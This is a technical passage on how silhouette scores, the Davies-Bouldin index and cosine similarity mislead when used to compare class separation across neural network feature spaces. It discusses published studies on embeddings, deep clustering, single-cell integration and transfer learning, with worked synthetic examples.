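Recommender systems are a simpler example of the freedom to rescale channels. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear matrix factorisation, which learns a vector, or embedding, for each user and item. The method predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

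Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the films have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of both films by 10 and dividing the user's first coordinate by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the films' cosine similarity to 99/101, or about 0.980.

Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the penalty that it uses. Steck and colleagues write the table of users and items as X and approximate it by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. They compare two penalties, where λ sets the strength and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries:

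λ‖ABᵀ‖²

λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The penalty on ABᵀ depends only on the product, so one can multiply the columns of A by any non-zero numbers and divide those of B by the same numbers without changing the training objective. Cosine similarities between items are then arbitrary. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of these numbers gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly 0. The penalty on XA and B separately, which resembles weight decay, fixes the scales and leaves only rotations free, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are a good measure of similarity.

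They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and trained 50-dimensional embeddings. The pattern of cosine similarities between items varied widely with the rescaling, even among choices they considered reasonable. They showed this in plots but did not score how well each version recovered the groups.

The mathematical results in Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus's "Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" cover only linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may use different regularisation penalties, but they did not test any deep networks. They suggest training on cosine similarity directly, standardising the data before training, or computing cosines from the model's predictions XABᵀ instead of the embeddings.

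In a reply titled *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) agrees with the mathematics but blames the training objective. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate is generally no longer allowed because it would change those lengths. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both give the same nearest neighbours. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions.

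Bouhsine's proof does not account for cases in which the changes to different coordinates cancel, leaving every vector's length the same. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by about 1.22 and the second by about 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). They still have length 1, but their cosine similarity is now 0.5. But with many items in varied directions, no unequal rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the argument holds for most realistic embeddings.

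The reply defends cosine similarity for models such as CLIP and SimCLR, which learn from images and scale their final embeddings to length 1 during training. This defense does not extend to the penultimate layer of an ordinary image classifier, where embeddings are not constrained to a fixed length. Bouhsine concedes that cosine similarity is problematic in deep networks where weight decay and other training techniques set the scales implicitly. The length constraint also does not align features with neurons, because rotating the embeddings preserves their length.

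### Comparing groupings that come from different networks

A similar problem arises with the silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index in deep clustering, where a network learns an activation space while grouping unlabelled images. Researchers often compare two networks' groupings by scoring each in its own network's space. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, call this the paired score and argue that it can rank the groupings wrongly even if the measure works perfectly within each space.

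A made-up example shows how. Grouping 1 matches the true classes better than grouping 2, and both spaces reflect this:

| | Score in space 1 | Score in space 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Grouping 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Within each space, grouping 1 has the higher score. But if grouping 1 came from network 1 and grouping 2 from network 2, the paired scores are 0.40 and 0.60, and the worse grouping wins. Wang and Ye split such a difference into two parts. Writing π(g | Z) for the score of grouping g in space Z,

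π(g₁ | Z₁) − π(g₂ | Z₂) = [π(g₁ | Z₁) − π(g₂ | Z₁)] − [π(g₂ | Z₂) − π(g₂ | Z₁)]

The first bracket is the difference between the groupings within space 1, here 0.10. The second is the difference between the spaces for the same grouping, here 0.30. The result is −0.20, so the difference between the spaces is larger than the difference between the groupings.

Their Theorem 1 states this in general terms. It assumes that the measure is consistent in both spaces, meaning that the probability that it ranks any two groupings correctly approaches 1 as the number of images grows. It also assumes that the spaces are "distinguishable". For any grouping, there must be a chance, which does not vanish as the number of images grows, that moving it to the other space raises its score by more than any regrouping within the original space could. Under these assumptions, if grouping 1 is at least as good as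 grouping 2, the probability that its paired score is at least as high does not approach 1.

The assumption of distinguishable spaces is that the space can matter more than the grouping, which is already much of the conclusion. The proof also allows an exception that the theorem's wording omits. If space 1 almost always gives a grouping at least as high a score as space 2 does, the paired scores rank the groupings correctly. The theorem therefore shows that paired scores aren't guaranteed to rank groupings correctly, and experiments would have to measure how often they mislead in practice.

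Wang and Ye's remedy, called ACE, scores every grouping in every space. It first discards spaces in which a statistical test finds no sign of more than one peak in the data. It then sorts the remaining spaces into sets, so that the spaces in each set rank the groupings similarly. Within each set, it takes a weighted average of the scores, giving more weight to spaces whose rankings agree with those of many others. The set with the highest average score supplies the final ranking. This step relies on good spaces tending to have higher scores, which Wang and Ye do not claim to have proved.

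Wang and Ye tested ACE on two deep clustering methods, JULE and DEPICT, using eight image collections for JULE and five for DEPICT. In one task they varied the training settings, with 42 combinations for JULE and 18 for DEPICT, and in the other they varied the number of clusters over ten values. The table gives the average rank correlation between each scoring method's results and the groupings' agreement with the true classes, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The silhouette scores use Euclidean distance, and the sign of the Davies-Bouldin index is reversed so that higher is better.

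| Method and task | Score | Paired | Average over all spaces | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JULE, training settings | Silhouette | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| JULE, training settings | Davies-Bouldin | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| DEPICT, training settings | Silhouette | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEPICT, training settings | Davies-Bouldin | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| JULE, number of clusters | Silhouette | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
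| JULE, number of clusters | Davies-Bouldin | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| DEPICT, number of clusters | Silhouette | −0.14 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DEPICT, number of clusters | Davies-Bouldin | −0.17 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Paired silhouette scores were informative in three of the four settings, but when DEPICT's number of clusters varied, they ranked the groupings slightly worse than chance. On a collection of faces of 41 people, paired scores were best at 5 clusters, while ACE gave 40 or 50 with several measures. Results also differed widely between collections, which the averages don't show. For JULE's training settings, the correlation between the paired silhouette score and the truth ranged from 0.04 to 0.72.

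The Davies-Bouldin index did poorly with JULE even under ACE, so using the same spaces for all groupings does not fix a measure poorly suited to the data. Wang and Ye also warn that ACE can fail when few of the spaces are good, and they recommend having at least ten.

### When the class labels are fixed

When a researcher scores class labels in two vision networks, the grouping is the same in both, so there is no better grouping to identify. The bracket that compares groupings is zero, and the whole difference in scores comes from the spaces. Wang and Ye's proof treats this as a special case, in which the paired scores show only which space gives the shared grouping the higher value.

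This is a flaw in deep clustering because, as Wang and Ye argue, a measure of clustering quality should give equal scores to two networks that arrive at the same grouping, as ACE does. But someone who compares networks using fixed labels wants to learn how their feature spaces differ, and ACE would remove that difference. So neither the theorem's conclusion nor ACE, its remedy, applies directly to this kind of comparison.

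The split into two brackets still applies, and it shows that a comparison with fixed labels measures only the difference between spaces. As in the four-point example, this difference can come from the scale of a single channel, which the next layer can undo. If one of two networks has a higher silhouette score, its classes are more compact relative to the distances between them. The score does not distinguish whether this is due to different features, a different arrangement of the same features, or different scales.

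### Scores adjusted for comparison between data sets

Two networks produce two sets of activation vectors, so comparing them resembles comparing two labelled data sets. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, asked what a score must satisfy for such comparisons to be fair. Earlier work by Ackerman and Ben-David had set out requirements for scores within one data set, for example that the score should improve when groups become tighter or move further apart. Jeon and colleagues add four axioms for comparisons between data sets:

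- **Data-cardinality invariance:** keeping the same random fraction of every class does not change the score.
- **Shift invariance:** adding the same constant to every distance does not change the score.
- **Class-cardinality invariance:** the score is the average, minimum or maximum of scores for pairs of classes, so that the number of classes has little influence.
- **Range invariance:** on every data set, the worst possible labelling scores 0 and the best scores 1.

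Shift invariance means that adding the same constant to every distance between points leaves the score unchanged. Jeon and colleagues include it because distances in high-dimensional data tend to grow while their variation stays about the same. The silhouette score is not shift invariant. If we add 2 to every distance in the four-point example, the differences b − a stay the same, but the distances we divide by grow, so the score falls from 0.646 to 0.479.

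Their adjustment replaces ratios of distances with ratios of exponentials, because e^(b+β)/e^(a+β) equals e^b/e^a for any constant β. They first divide the distances by a measure of their spread, so uniform scaling still has no effect. To satisfy the class-cardinality axiom, they score each pair of classes separately and average the results.

The Davies-Bouldin index also needs a range adjustment, which estimates the lowest score from random labellings. No labelling of the four points gives a silhouette score above 0.646, so the silhouette score also fails the range invariance axiom as worded, although Jeon and colleagues consider its range acceptable without adjustment.

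To test the adjusted scores, they ranked 96 labelled data sets by how well the labels match natural clusters. They approximated the true ranking by running nine clustering algorithms on each data set and recording the best agreement with the labels. By one common measure of agreement, adjustment raised the silhouette score's rank correlation with this approximation from 0.56 to 0.90, and the Davies-Bouldin index's from 0.71 to 0.83. Classifier accuracy was a poorer guide, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.55, because a good classifier can separate classes that have no gap between them.

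The adjustments also mattered within a single data set. Jeon and colleagues shuffled between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels, in steps of 10, and checked whether the scores fell as the labels got worse. The Davies-Bouldin index had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct order. The silhouette score's correlation averaged only 0.53 before adjustment, with large differences between data sets, and 0.88 after. It may have been low before adjustment because fully shuffled labels have a silhouette score near 0, while real classes that overlap or differ greatly in spread can score below that.

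In a separate test with artificial clusters, Jeon and colleagues added noisy dimensions and measured how much each score changed. The adjusted silhouette score was no more stable than the original, so its better ranking of the 96 data sets does not prove that the adjustment removes the influence of dimension.

The axioms also do not address changes of scale in single directions. In the original four-point example, classes A and B are the labelling with the highest silhouette score. After the stretch along the diagonal, "small" and "large" score higher. If a measure satisfies range invariance and ranks the same labelling best as the silhouette score does, it must give classes A and B a score of 1 before the stretch and less than 1 after it, even though the next layer can read the same information from both sets of points. Rotation does not change the adjusted scores either, because they depend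 only on distances. Jeon and colleagues suggest using the adjusted scores to compare the activation spaces of large models but leave this to future work.

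## Tests on synthetic data: dimension, pooling and number of classes

Nobody knows in advance how well a trained network separates the classes in its activation space, so a surprising score could be due to the network or to the formula. With synthetic data, the experimenter sets the distance between classes and can check whether the scores reflect it.

### The same two classes in more dimensions

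Suppose the activation vectors of each of two classes follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every dimension, independently of the other dimensions, and the two centres are 6 apart. The best possible classifier uses only a vector's position along the line through the two centres. The halfway point is 3 standard deviations from each centre, so this classifier is right for 99.87 per cent of images. Adding dimensions in which the classes do not differ leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes the silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index much worse.

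| Dimensions | Mean distance within a class | Mean distance between classes | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 0.02 | 7.5 |
| 2,048 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 0.004 | 15.1 |

In each of d dimensions, the difference between two vectors of the same class has variance 2, so their squared distance averages 2d. For two vectors of different classes it averages 2d + 36. Taking square roots gives approximations that work well from about ten dimensions upwards:

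silhouette ≈ 1 − √(2d / (2d + 36))

Davies-Bouldin ≈ 2√d / 6

The cause is distance concentration. As the number of dimensions increases, distances between points grow but their spread stays about the same, so they become nearly equal relative to their size. Beyer and colleagues drew attention to this in a 1999 paper on nearest-neighbour search, because a point's nearest neighbour may then be hardly closer than its farthest. Within one of the classes above, distances average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9 in 2 dimensions, and 32 with a standard deviation of 1.0 in 512 dimensions.

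The classifier avoids this problem because it subtracts the squared distance to one centre from the squared distance to the other, which cancels the dimensions without class information. The difference averages 36, with a standard deviation of 12, regardless of the number of dimensions. The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index instead divide by distances or spreads to which every dimension contributes. The classifier is still right about 99.8 per cent of the time in 512 dimensions when it uses centres estimated from 1,000 images per class instead of the true centres.

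A silhouette score of 0.02 in a 512-dimensional space can reflect real class separation, although the textbook cut-offs would count it as none. Shuffling the labels in the same space lowers the silhouette score to practically 0 and raises the Davies-Bouldin index from 7.5 to about 45. Both scores therefore differ between true and shuffled labels, but their usual scales don't apply. In two dimensions, the silhouette score can be much higher even when classes overlap heavily. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (Zhang, Zhong and Yuan, 2019) reports a score of 0.430 for 400 people described by height and weight and labelled "male" or "female", although the two classes overlap so much that the data look like a single cloud.

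Width alone can therefore determine which of two networks scores better. Suppose two networks, with 512 and 2,048 neurons in their penultimate layers, encode the two Gaussian classes with the same gap between them and the same noise in each neuron. Both allow 99.87 per cent accuracy, but the narrower network has about four times the silhouette score and half the Davies-Bouldin index.

Real neurons are correlated, so the number of neurons is only a rough guide. Let D be the distance between the centres and V the within-class variance added up over all neurons. If the variance is spread over many directions,

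silhouette ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + D²/(2V))

Adding neurons that carry only noise increases V and lowers the score. Adding copies of existing neurons increases D² and V by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. Adding neurons that carry enough information about the classes raises the score.

In *Clustering Evaluation in High-Dimensional Data*, Tomašev and Radovanović (2016) computed 17 indexes on synthetic data sets of 10,000 points, with 2 to 300 dimensions and 2 to 20 Gaussian clusters. When they scored the true clusters, both the silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index improved as the number of dimensions grew. This result is the opposite of the one in the table above, probably because their clusters differ in many dimensions, so the centres move apart as dimensions are added.

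Tomašev and Radovanović also scored the groups that k-means found in the same data. The silhouette score of these groups could fall as dimension increased, especially when clusters overlapped, even though the groups matched the true clusters better in high dimensions. Tomašev and Radovanović warn that the result of a comparison that ignores dimensionality can be an artefact of it.

### What pooling does to the scores

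Average pooling also changes V. Suppose a layer has 512 channels and a 4 by 4 grid of positions, with independent noise of variance 1 everywhere, and the two class means differ by 6 in one channel at every position. Flattened into vectors of 8,192 numbers, the features have a silhouette score of 0.02 and a Davies-Bouldin index of 7.5. Pooling keeps the gap of 6 but divides the noise variance by 16, which raises the silhouette score to 0.20 and lowers the Davies-Bouldin index to 1.9, although a classifier can separate the classes equally well before and after.

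If the classes differ at only one of the 16 positions, pooling shrinks the gap from 6 to 0.375 and the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.25. The best accuracy drops from 99.87 to 77 per cent. But the silhouette stays at about 0.001 and the Davies-Bouldin index at about 30, because D² and V shrink by the same factor. Pooling can therefore destroy most of the class information without affecting the scores. It can also improve the scores when the classes are no easier to tell apart.

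### Cosine similarities in a layer without classes

A cosine-similarity histogram has to be compared with the one a layer would produce if its activations had no class structure. The baselines below are calculated by assuming that all neurons are independent and have the same distribution.

The first case is a layer of d neurons without a ReLU, in which each activation is as likely to be positive as negative. The cosine of two activation vectors is the sum of the d products of their coordinates, after both vectors are scaled to length 1. Positive and negative products balance, so the mean cosine is 0. Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so each squared product averages 1/d², and the sum of the d products has a variance of 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosines is therefore 1/√d, so a wider layer has a narrower histogram even if it has learned nothing. The standard deviation is 0.044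 for 512 neurons and 0.022 for 2,048.

With a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, and the mean is no longer 0. For a neuron with mean activation m and mean squared activation q, the dot product of two vectors is about dm² and the squared length of each is about dq. The mean cosine is then about m²/q. If the inputs to the ReLU are standard normal, m is 1/√(2π) and q is 1/2, so

mean cosine ≈ 1/π ≈ 0.32

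Averaging k independent positions leaves m unchanged but divides the variance of the activation, q − m², by k. The mean cosine becomes

m² / (m² + (q − m²)/k) = k / (k + π − 1)

which is 0.88 for a 4 by 4 grid and 0.96 for the 7 by 7 grid of ResNet-50. All pooled vectors end up close to the same average vector, so they point in nearly the same direction.

Sparser activations have the opposite effect. Subtracting a constant from every ReLU input leaves fewer neurons active, which reduces m² faster than q. The table shows the resulting mean cosines for constants of 0, 1 and 2.

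| Share of activations above zero | No pooling | 16 positions | 49 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 16% | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 2.3% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In noise with no classes or features, the mean cosine similarity after pooling over 16 positions falls from 0.88 to 0.62 when the share of active neurons falls from 50 to 16 per cent. If one trained network has a lower mean than another, the cause could therefore be sparser activation rather than better feature separation.

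These values do not carry over directly to trained networks. Neighbouring positions in a picture are correlated, so 16 positions average out less noise than 16 independent ones would. Channels also differ in how often they are active. Shuffling each channel's activations among the images, independently of the other channels, gives a baseline for a particular layer. The channels keep their means and sparsity, but the vectors no longer describe any actual image.

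### More classes and unequal classes

The number of classes matters because both scores depend on how well each image or class is separated from the nearest other class. Adding a class doesn't change the distances within the existing classes. For an image in an existing class, the mean distance to the nearest other class can only stay the same or shrink, so its silhouette cannot rise. Similarly, an existing class's worst Davies-Bouldin ratio cannot fall.

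In the four-point example, class A is at (3, 0) and (5, 0) and class B is at (0, 3) and (0, 5). Adding an equally compact class C at (4, 3) and (4, 5) lowers the silhouette score from 0.646 to 0.497 and raises the Davies-Bouldin index from 0.354 to 0.5, although A and B have not moved. A new class far from both would improve the two averages because its own values would be better than those of A and B. In practice, adding classes tends to worsen both scores, since all classes share one activation space and each new class may be a close neighbour of an existing one.

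With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a husky image's silhouette may depend on its distance to the malamute class but not on its distance to the other 998 classes. Scores for networks tested on ten classes and on a hundred are therefore not comparable. Tomašev and Radovanović found that all 17 of their indexes were sensitive to the number of clusters.

When class sizes are unequal, a silhouette score averaged over images mostly describes the large classes. The Davies-Bouldin index counts every class equally, but it uses the centre of each class, and a centre estimated from a few images is inaccurate. In high dimensions, this error makes a rare class look better separated than it is. For the two Gaussian classes in 512 dimensions, with 1,000 images of one and 5 of the other, the estimated centres are about 11.8 apart instead of 6, because the average of 5 noisy vectors lies far from the true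 centre. The index is then 3.6, compared with 7.4 for 1,000 images of each class. The silhouette score doesn't have this bias because it doesn't use centres. Anfossi and Chicco (2026) also list imbalance among the weaknesses of the Davies-Bouldin index, along with high dimensions and clusters that are not compact.

Class imbalance also changes a cosine histogram of all pairs. If one of ten classes makes up half of the images and the other nine share the rest equally, 28 per cent of pairs are from the same class, compared with about 10 per cent when the classes are equal in size. With mean cosines of 0.8 for same-class pairs and 0.3 for different-class pairs, this raises the overall mean from 0.35 to 0.44.

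### Classes that are not round

Zhang and colleagues built a two-dimensional data set in which one class is a clump of about 800 points and the other is two clumps of about 1,000 and 1,200 points. The class labels have a silhouette score of 0.608 and a Davies-Bouldin index of 0.554. Labelling the three clumps separately improves these to 0.746 and 0.347. No two clumps overlap, so the class labels' worse scores are due only to the distance between the second class's two clumps.

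An inaccurate grouping can also score better than the actual labels. In the data on height and weight, splitting people into two groups with k-means gives a silhouette score of 0.531 and a Davies-Bouldin index of 0.632, compared with 0.430 and 0.759 for the actual labels. But the groups match the labels only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.569, where 1 means full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

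Two concentric rings are a more extreme case. Suppose one class lies evenly on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 5. Points on the outer ring are on average 6.4 from each other but 5.05 from points on the inner ring, so their silhouettes are about −0.21. Points on the inner ring have silhouettes of about 0.75, and the overall average is 0.27. The Davies-Bouldin index is infinite because both classes have the same centre.

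Gauss and colleagues designed their index, DCSI, for such shapes. It first discards stray points, keeping only "core points" that have enough neighbours of their own class within a set radius. It then compares two distances:

- the separation, which is the smallest distance between core points of different classes
- the connectedness, which is the longest link in the shortest network that joins all core points of a class (for two classes, the larger of the two values)

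The index is q/(1 + q), where q is the separation divided by the connectedness. With more than two classes, it is the average over all pairs of classes. For the two rings, with 100 evenly spaced points on each, the separation is 4 and the longest link is 0.31. If all points count as core points, the index is 0.93 out of a possible 1.

On synthetic data, DCSI correlated strongly with how well DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for connected dense regions, recovered the classes. DCSI was not robust when several classes overlapped. It also depends on the radius and the required number of neighbours, for which Gauss and colleagues say there is no single best choice. Like the other scores, it does not change under rotation.

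Rings are unlikely in the penultimate layer of an accurate classifier, because the final linear layer could not separate them. Elongated classes and classes made of several clumps are still possible.

### How the scores perform in benchmarks

Despite these weaknesses, both scores do well in comparisons of clustering indexes. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, tested 26 indexes on 16,177 synthetic data sets with 2 to 50 clusters in 2 to 200 dimensions. They used each of eight clustering algorithms to divide every data set into different numbers of groups. They then used each index to pick the best grouping, and checked whether this was also the one closest to the true clusters according to six measures of agreement.

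The silhouette score picked the best grouping in 57.2 per cent of cases, more often than any other index. The Davies-Bouldin index came seventh with 47.6 per cent. The gap was larger when the indexes were used to rank all groupings from best to worst. The silhouette score had the highest average rank correlation with the true order, 0.69, while the Davies-Bouldin index came sixteenth with 0.32. The Davies-Bouldin index did especially poorly at ranking groupings with too many clusters. In a comparison limited to two convex clusters, Chicco, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative than Dunn*, rated both above four other measures.

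All the clusters in the benchmark by Simpson and colleagues are roughly round, which favours the silhouette score. Every dimension also helps to distinguish the clusters, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may not be typical of real data. Even so, the best index failed to find the best grouping in more than 40 per cent of cases.

High dimension need not prevent such indexes from identifying the number of clusters. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) examines how well they do this as dimensions are added. With well-separated Gaussian clusters, most of them remained as good or got better. This is compatible with distance concentration, which affects the scores of all groupings of a data set, so the right grouping can still have the highest score even if that score is only 0.02. For example, the true labels of the two Gaussian classes in 512 dimensions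 still score better than shuffled ones.

Comparing two networks is a different task, with one set of labels and two feature spaces. None of these benchmarks tests whether the space with the higher score has better separated classes.

### A misranking in single-cell biology

Biologists have used the silhouette score for this second task. Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. When biologists combine data from several laboratories or donors, cells from the same source, or batch, resemble one another for purely technical reasons. Integration methods try to correct for this by computing an embedding, a vector for each cell, in which batches mix but cell types stay apart. Researchers choose between methods by computing silhouette scores for the same labels in each method's embedding.

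Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, examined two versions of the silhouette score. The first uses cell types as labels and rescales the silhouette to a range of 0 to 1, where higher values mean better separated types. The second uses batches as labels and computes 1 − |s| for each cell within its cell type, where s is the cell's silhouette. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the batches are well mixed.

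In two-dimensional simulations, the cell-type scores were 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93 for three arrangements of cell types that Rautenstrauch and Ohler consider equally valid biologically. Three other arrangements all scored 0.65, although one had strong batch effects and another simply had similar cell types.

The batch score also has a problem they call the nearest-cluster issue. Suppose four batches form two pairs that lie far apart, and the batches within each pair overlap completely. Each cell's nearest other batch is then the one it overlaps with, so its silhouette is about 0 and the batch score is close to 1. In their simulation, the score was 0.98 both with strong batch effects of this kind and with no batch effects.

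They then compared embeddings of real data, from no integration to the most effective integration. The results differed between the two scores:

| Data | Cell-type score | Batch score |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, 24,704 cells | Almost the same for no integration and poor integration | Favoured worse embeddings |
| Lung, 584,944 cells | Similar for poor and effective integration | Correct order, but small differences |
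| Breast, 51,367 cells | Correct order | Reversed order, with the worst embedding first |

The clearest documented failure is the batch score's reversed ranking for breast tissue, but the cell-type score is a closer parallel to vision networks, where researchers want classes to be separate, not mixed. The cell-type score did not reverse the order in any of the three data sets, but in two it barely distinguished embeddings of different quality. Biologists also have other evidence about which embedding is better, such as how it was produced, but researchers comparing two vision networks often have no such independent ranking.

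Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used a silhouette-based batch score, and urge researchers to stop using the unadjusted scores to compare integration methods. For batches, they propose replacing the distance to the nearest other batch with the mean distance to cells in all other batches. For cell types, they recommend running a clustering algorithm in each embedding and measuring how well the clusters match the labels. This approach ranked the embeddings as expected in all three data sets. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (2026) proposes another measure for batches, on the grounds that each existing one covers only part of what makes an integration good.

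## Training experiments that change class separation

Researchers can study the effects of better class separation by altering a network's training, measuring how the separation changes, and then testing the resulting networks on another task. A common test is transfer, in which the researcher freezes the network, feeds it images from another dataset, and trains a linear probe to recognise the new classes. A probe that distinguishes car models needs features such as headlight shape, which the original training may never have required.

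### Nine objectives for one network

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different objectives. An objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training minimises. The standard one for classifiers, softmax cross-entropy, converts the class scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Five of the alternatives keep this loss but add a restraint:

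- label smoothing, which asks for slightly less than full probability on the correct class
- dropout, which randomly sets penultimate activations to zero during training
- a stronger weight decay on the final layer
- a penalty on large class scores
- a fixed length for the vector of class scores

Cosine softmax computes each class score from the cosine between the activation vector and that class's weights. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error fits the class scores to target numbers.

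For each objective, Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks from different random starting weights. They measured class separation in the penultimate layer with an index based on cosine distance:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the mean cosine distance between images of the same class, averaged over classes, and d_total is the mean cosine distance between images, averaged over all pairs of classes, including each class with itself. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if the feature vectors of all images in a class point in the same direction. The four-point example has an R² of 1.

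If all thousand classes were equally far apart, the silhouette score with cosine distance would nearly equal R², and the Davies-Bouldin index on vectors scaled to length 1 would be about √(2(1 − R²)/R²). Real classes have near neighbours, so both scores would be worse.

The table lists R² on the training images, accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, and linear-probe accuracy on three other datasets, which cover dishes of food, 196 car models, and breeds of cats and dogs. All accuracies are percentages.

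| Objective | R² | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Fixed score length | 0.517 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.572 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Score penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
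| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Every alternative objective separated the classes better than softmax, and all except squared error also produced a statistically significant improvement in ImageNet accuracy. But their probes did worse on most other datasets. Across the nine objectives, class separation (R²) and mean transfer accuracy over eight datasets had a rank correlation of −0.93. Squared error separated the classes best by a wide margin, but its probe correctly classified only 15.3 per cent of the cars, about a quarter as many as the softmax probe.

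The choice of distance hardly matters here. With Euclidean distance, R² is 0.337 for softmax and 0.842 for squared error, and the order of the nine objectives stays the same. With cosine distance, R² differs by at most 0.0006 between random starts. So the scores reflect a real effect of training, but ranking these networks from highest to lowest score would nearly reverse their order by how usable their features are.

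Transfer accuracy tests whether a linear classifier can detect features that were not needed to predict the training labels, which is closer to the looser sense of disentangled features. It does not test whether each feature has its own neuron. A probe can also fail when a feature is still present but has become too weak to detect with a limited number of training images and a penalty on large weights.

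### One objective at eight temperatures

The nine objectives differ in many ways, so something other than separation could explain the drop in transfer. Kornblith and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. The loss divides each cosine by this temperature before computing probabilities.

The temperature sets how much more closely an image's vector must align with the weights of its own class than with those of other classes to get a high probability for the correct class. Suppose an image has the same cosine with the weights of all 999 wrong classes. At a temperature of 0.01, the correct class gets a probability of 96 per cent if its cosine is 0.1 higher than the others. The difference must be 0.8 to give the same probability at a temperature of 0.08. Higher temperatures therefore push the images of a class closer together.

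| Temperature | R² | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy barely changes, while R² rises by 0.21 and accuracy on cars falls by 19 points. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on their own task but differ greatly in class separation. Here, the network with greater separation has features that are less useful for other tasks.

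Accuracy can also rise with almost no change in class separation. When Kornblith and colleagues added AutoAugment, which distorts the training images in varied ways, softmax accuracy rose from 77.0 to 77.7 per cent, while R² rose only from 0.349 to 0.353.

### What happens in the other layers

Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different objectives using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The networks were much alike for the first two thirds of their depth and diverged only after that. Sparsity in the penultimate layer also differed, with 92.8 per cent of activations above zero for softmax and less than 25 per cent for cosine softmax, squared error and the fixed score length. Such a difference can shift a cosine-similarity histogram by itself.

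When the researchers retrained the whole network on the new task instead of freezing it, the objective made little difference. Accuracy on cars was 91.3 per cent after softmax and 91.4 per cent after squared error. The earlier layers of the squared-error network had evidently kept features useful for recognising cars, even though a probe on the penultimate layer did poorly. A separation score from the penultimate layer therefore describes that layer and is weak evidence about the features of the network as a whole.

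### When greater separation helps

Greater separation helps when the new task uses the same classes as the original training. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layer of each network and trained a new one to recognise the thousand ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, about 40 per class, that the network had not seen in training. The softmax networks did worst, and networks with greater class separation did substantially better. Kornblith and colleagues describe the well-separated representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training images.

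The results on pets fit this account. Pets is the dataset where objectives with somewhat more class separation than softmax did slightly better, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Mapping an ImageNet classifier's predictions to breeds gives 71.2 per cent accuracy. The same method gives 4.0 per cent on cars, where no classes overlap.

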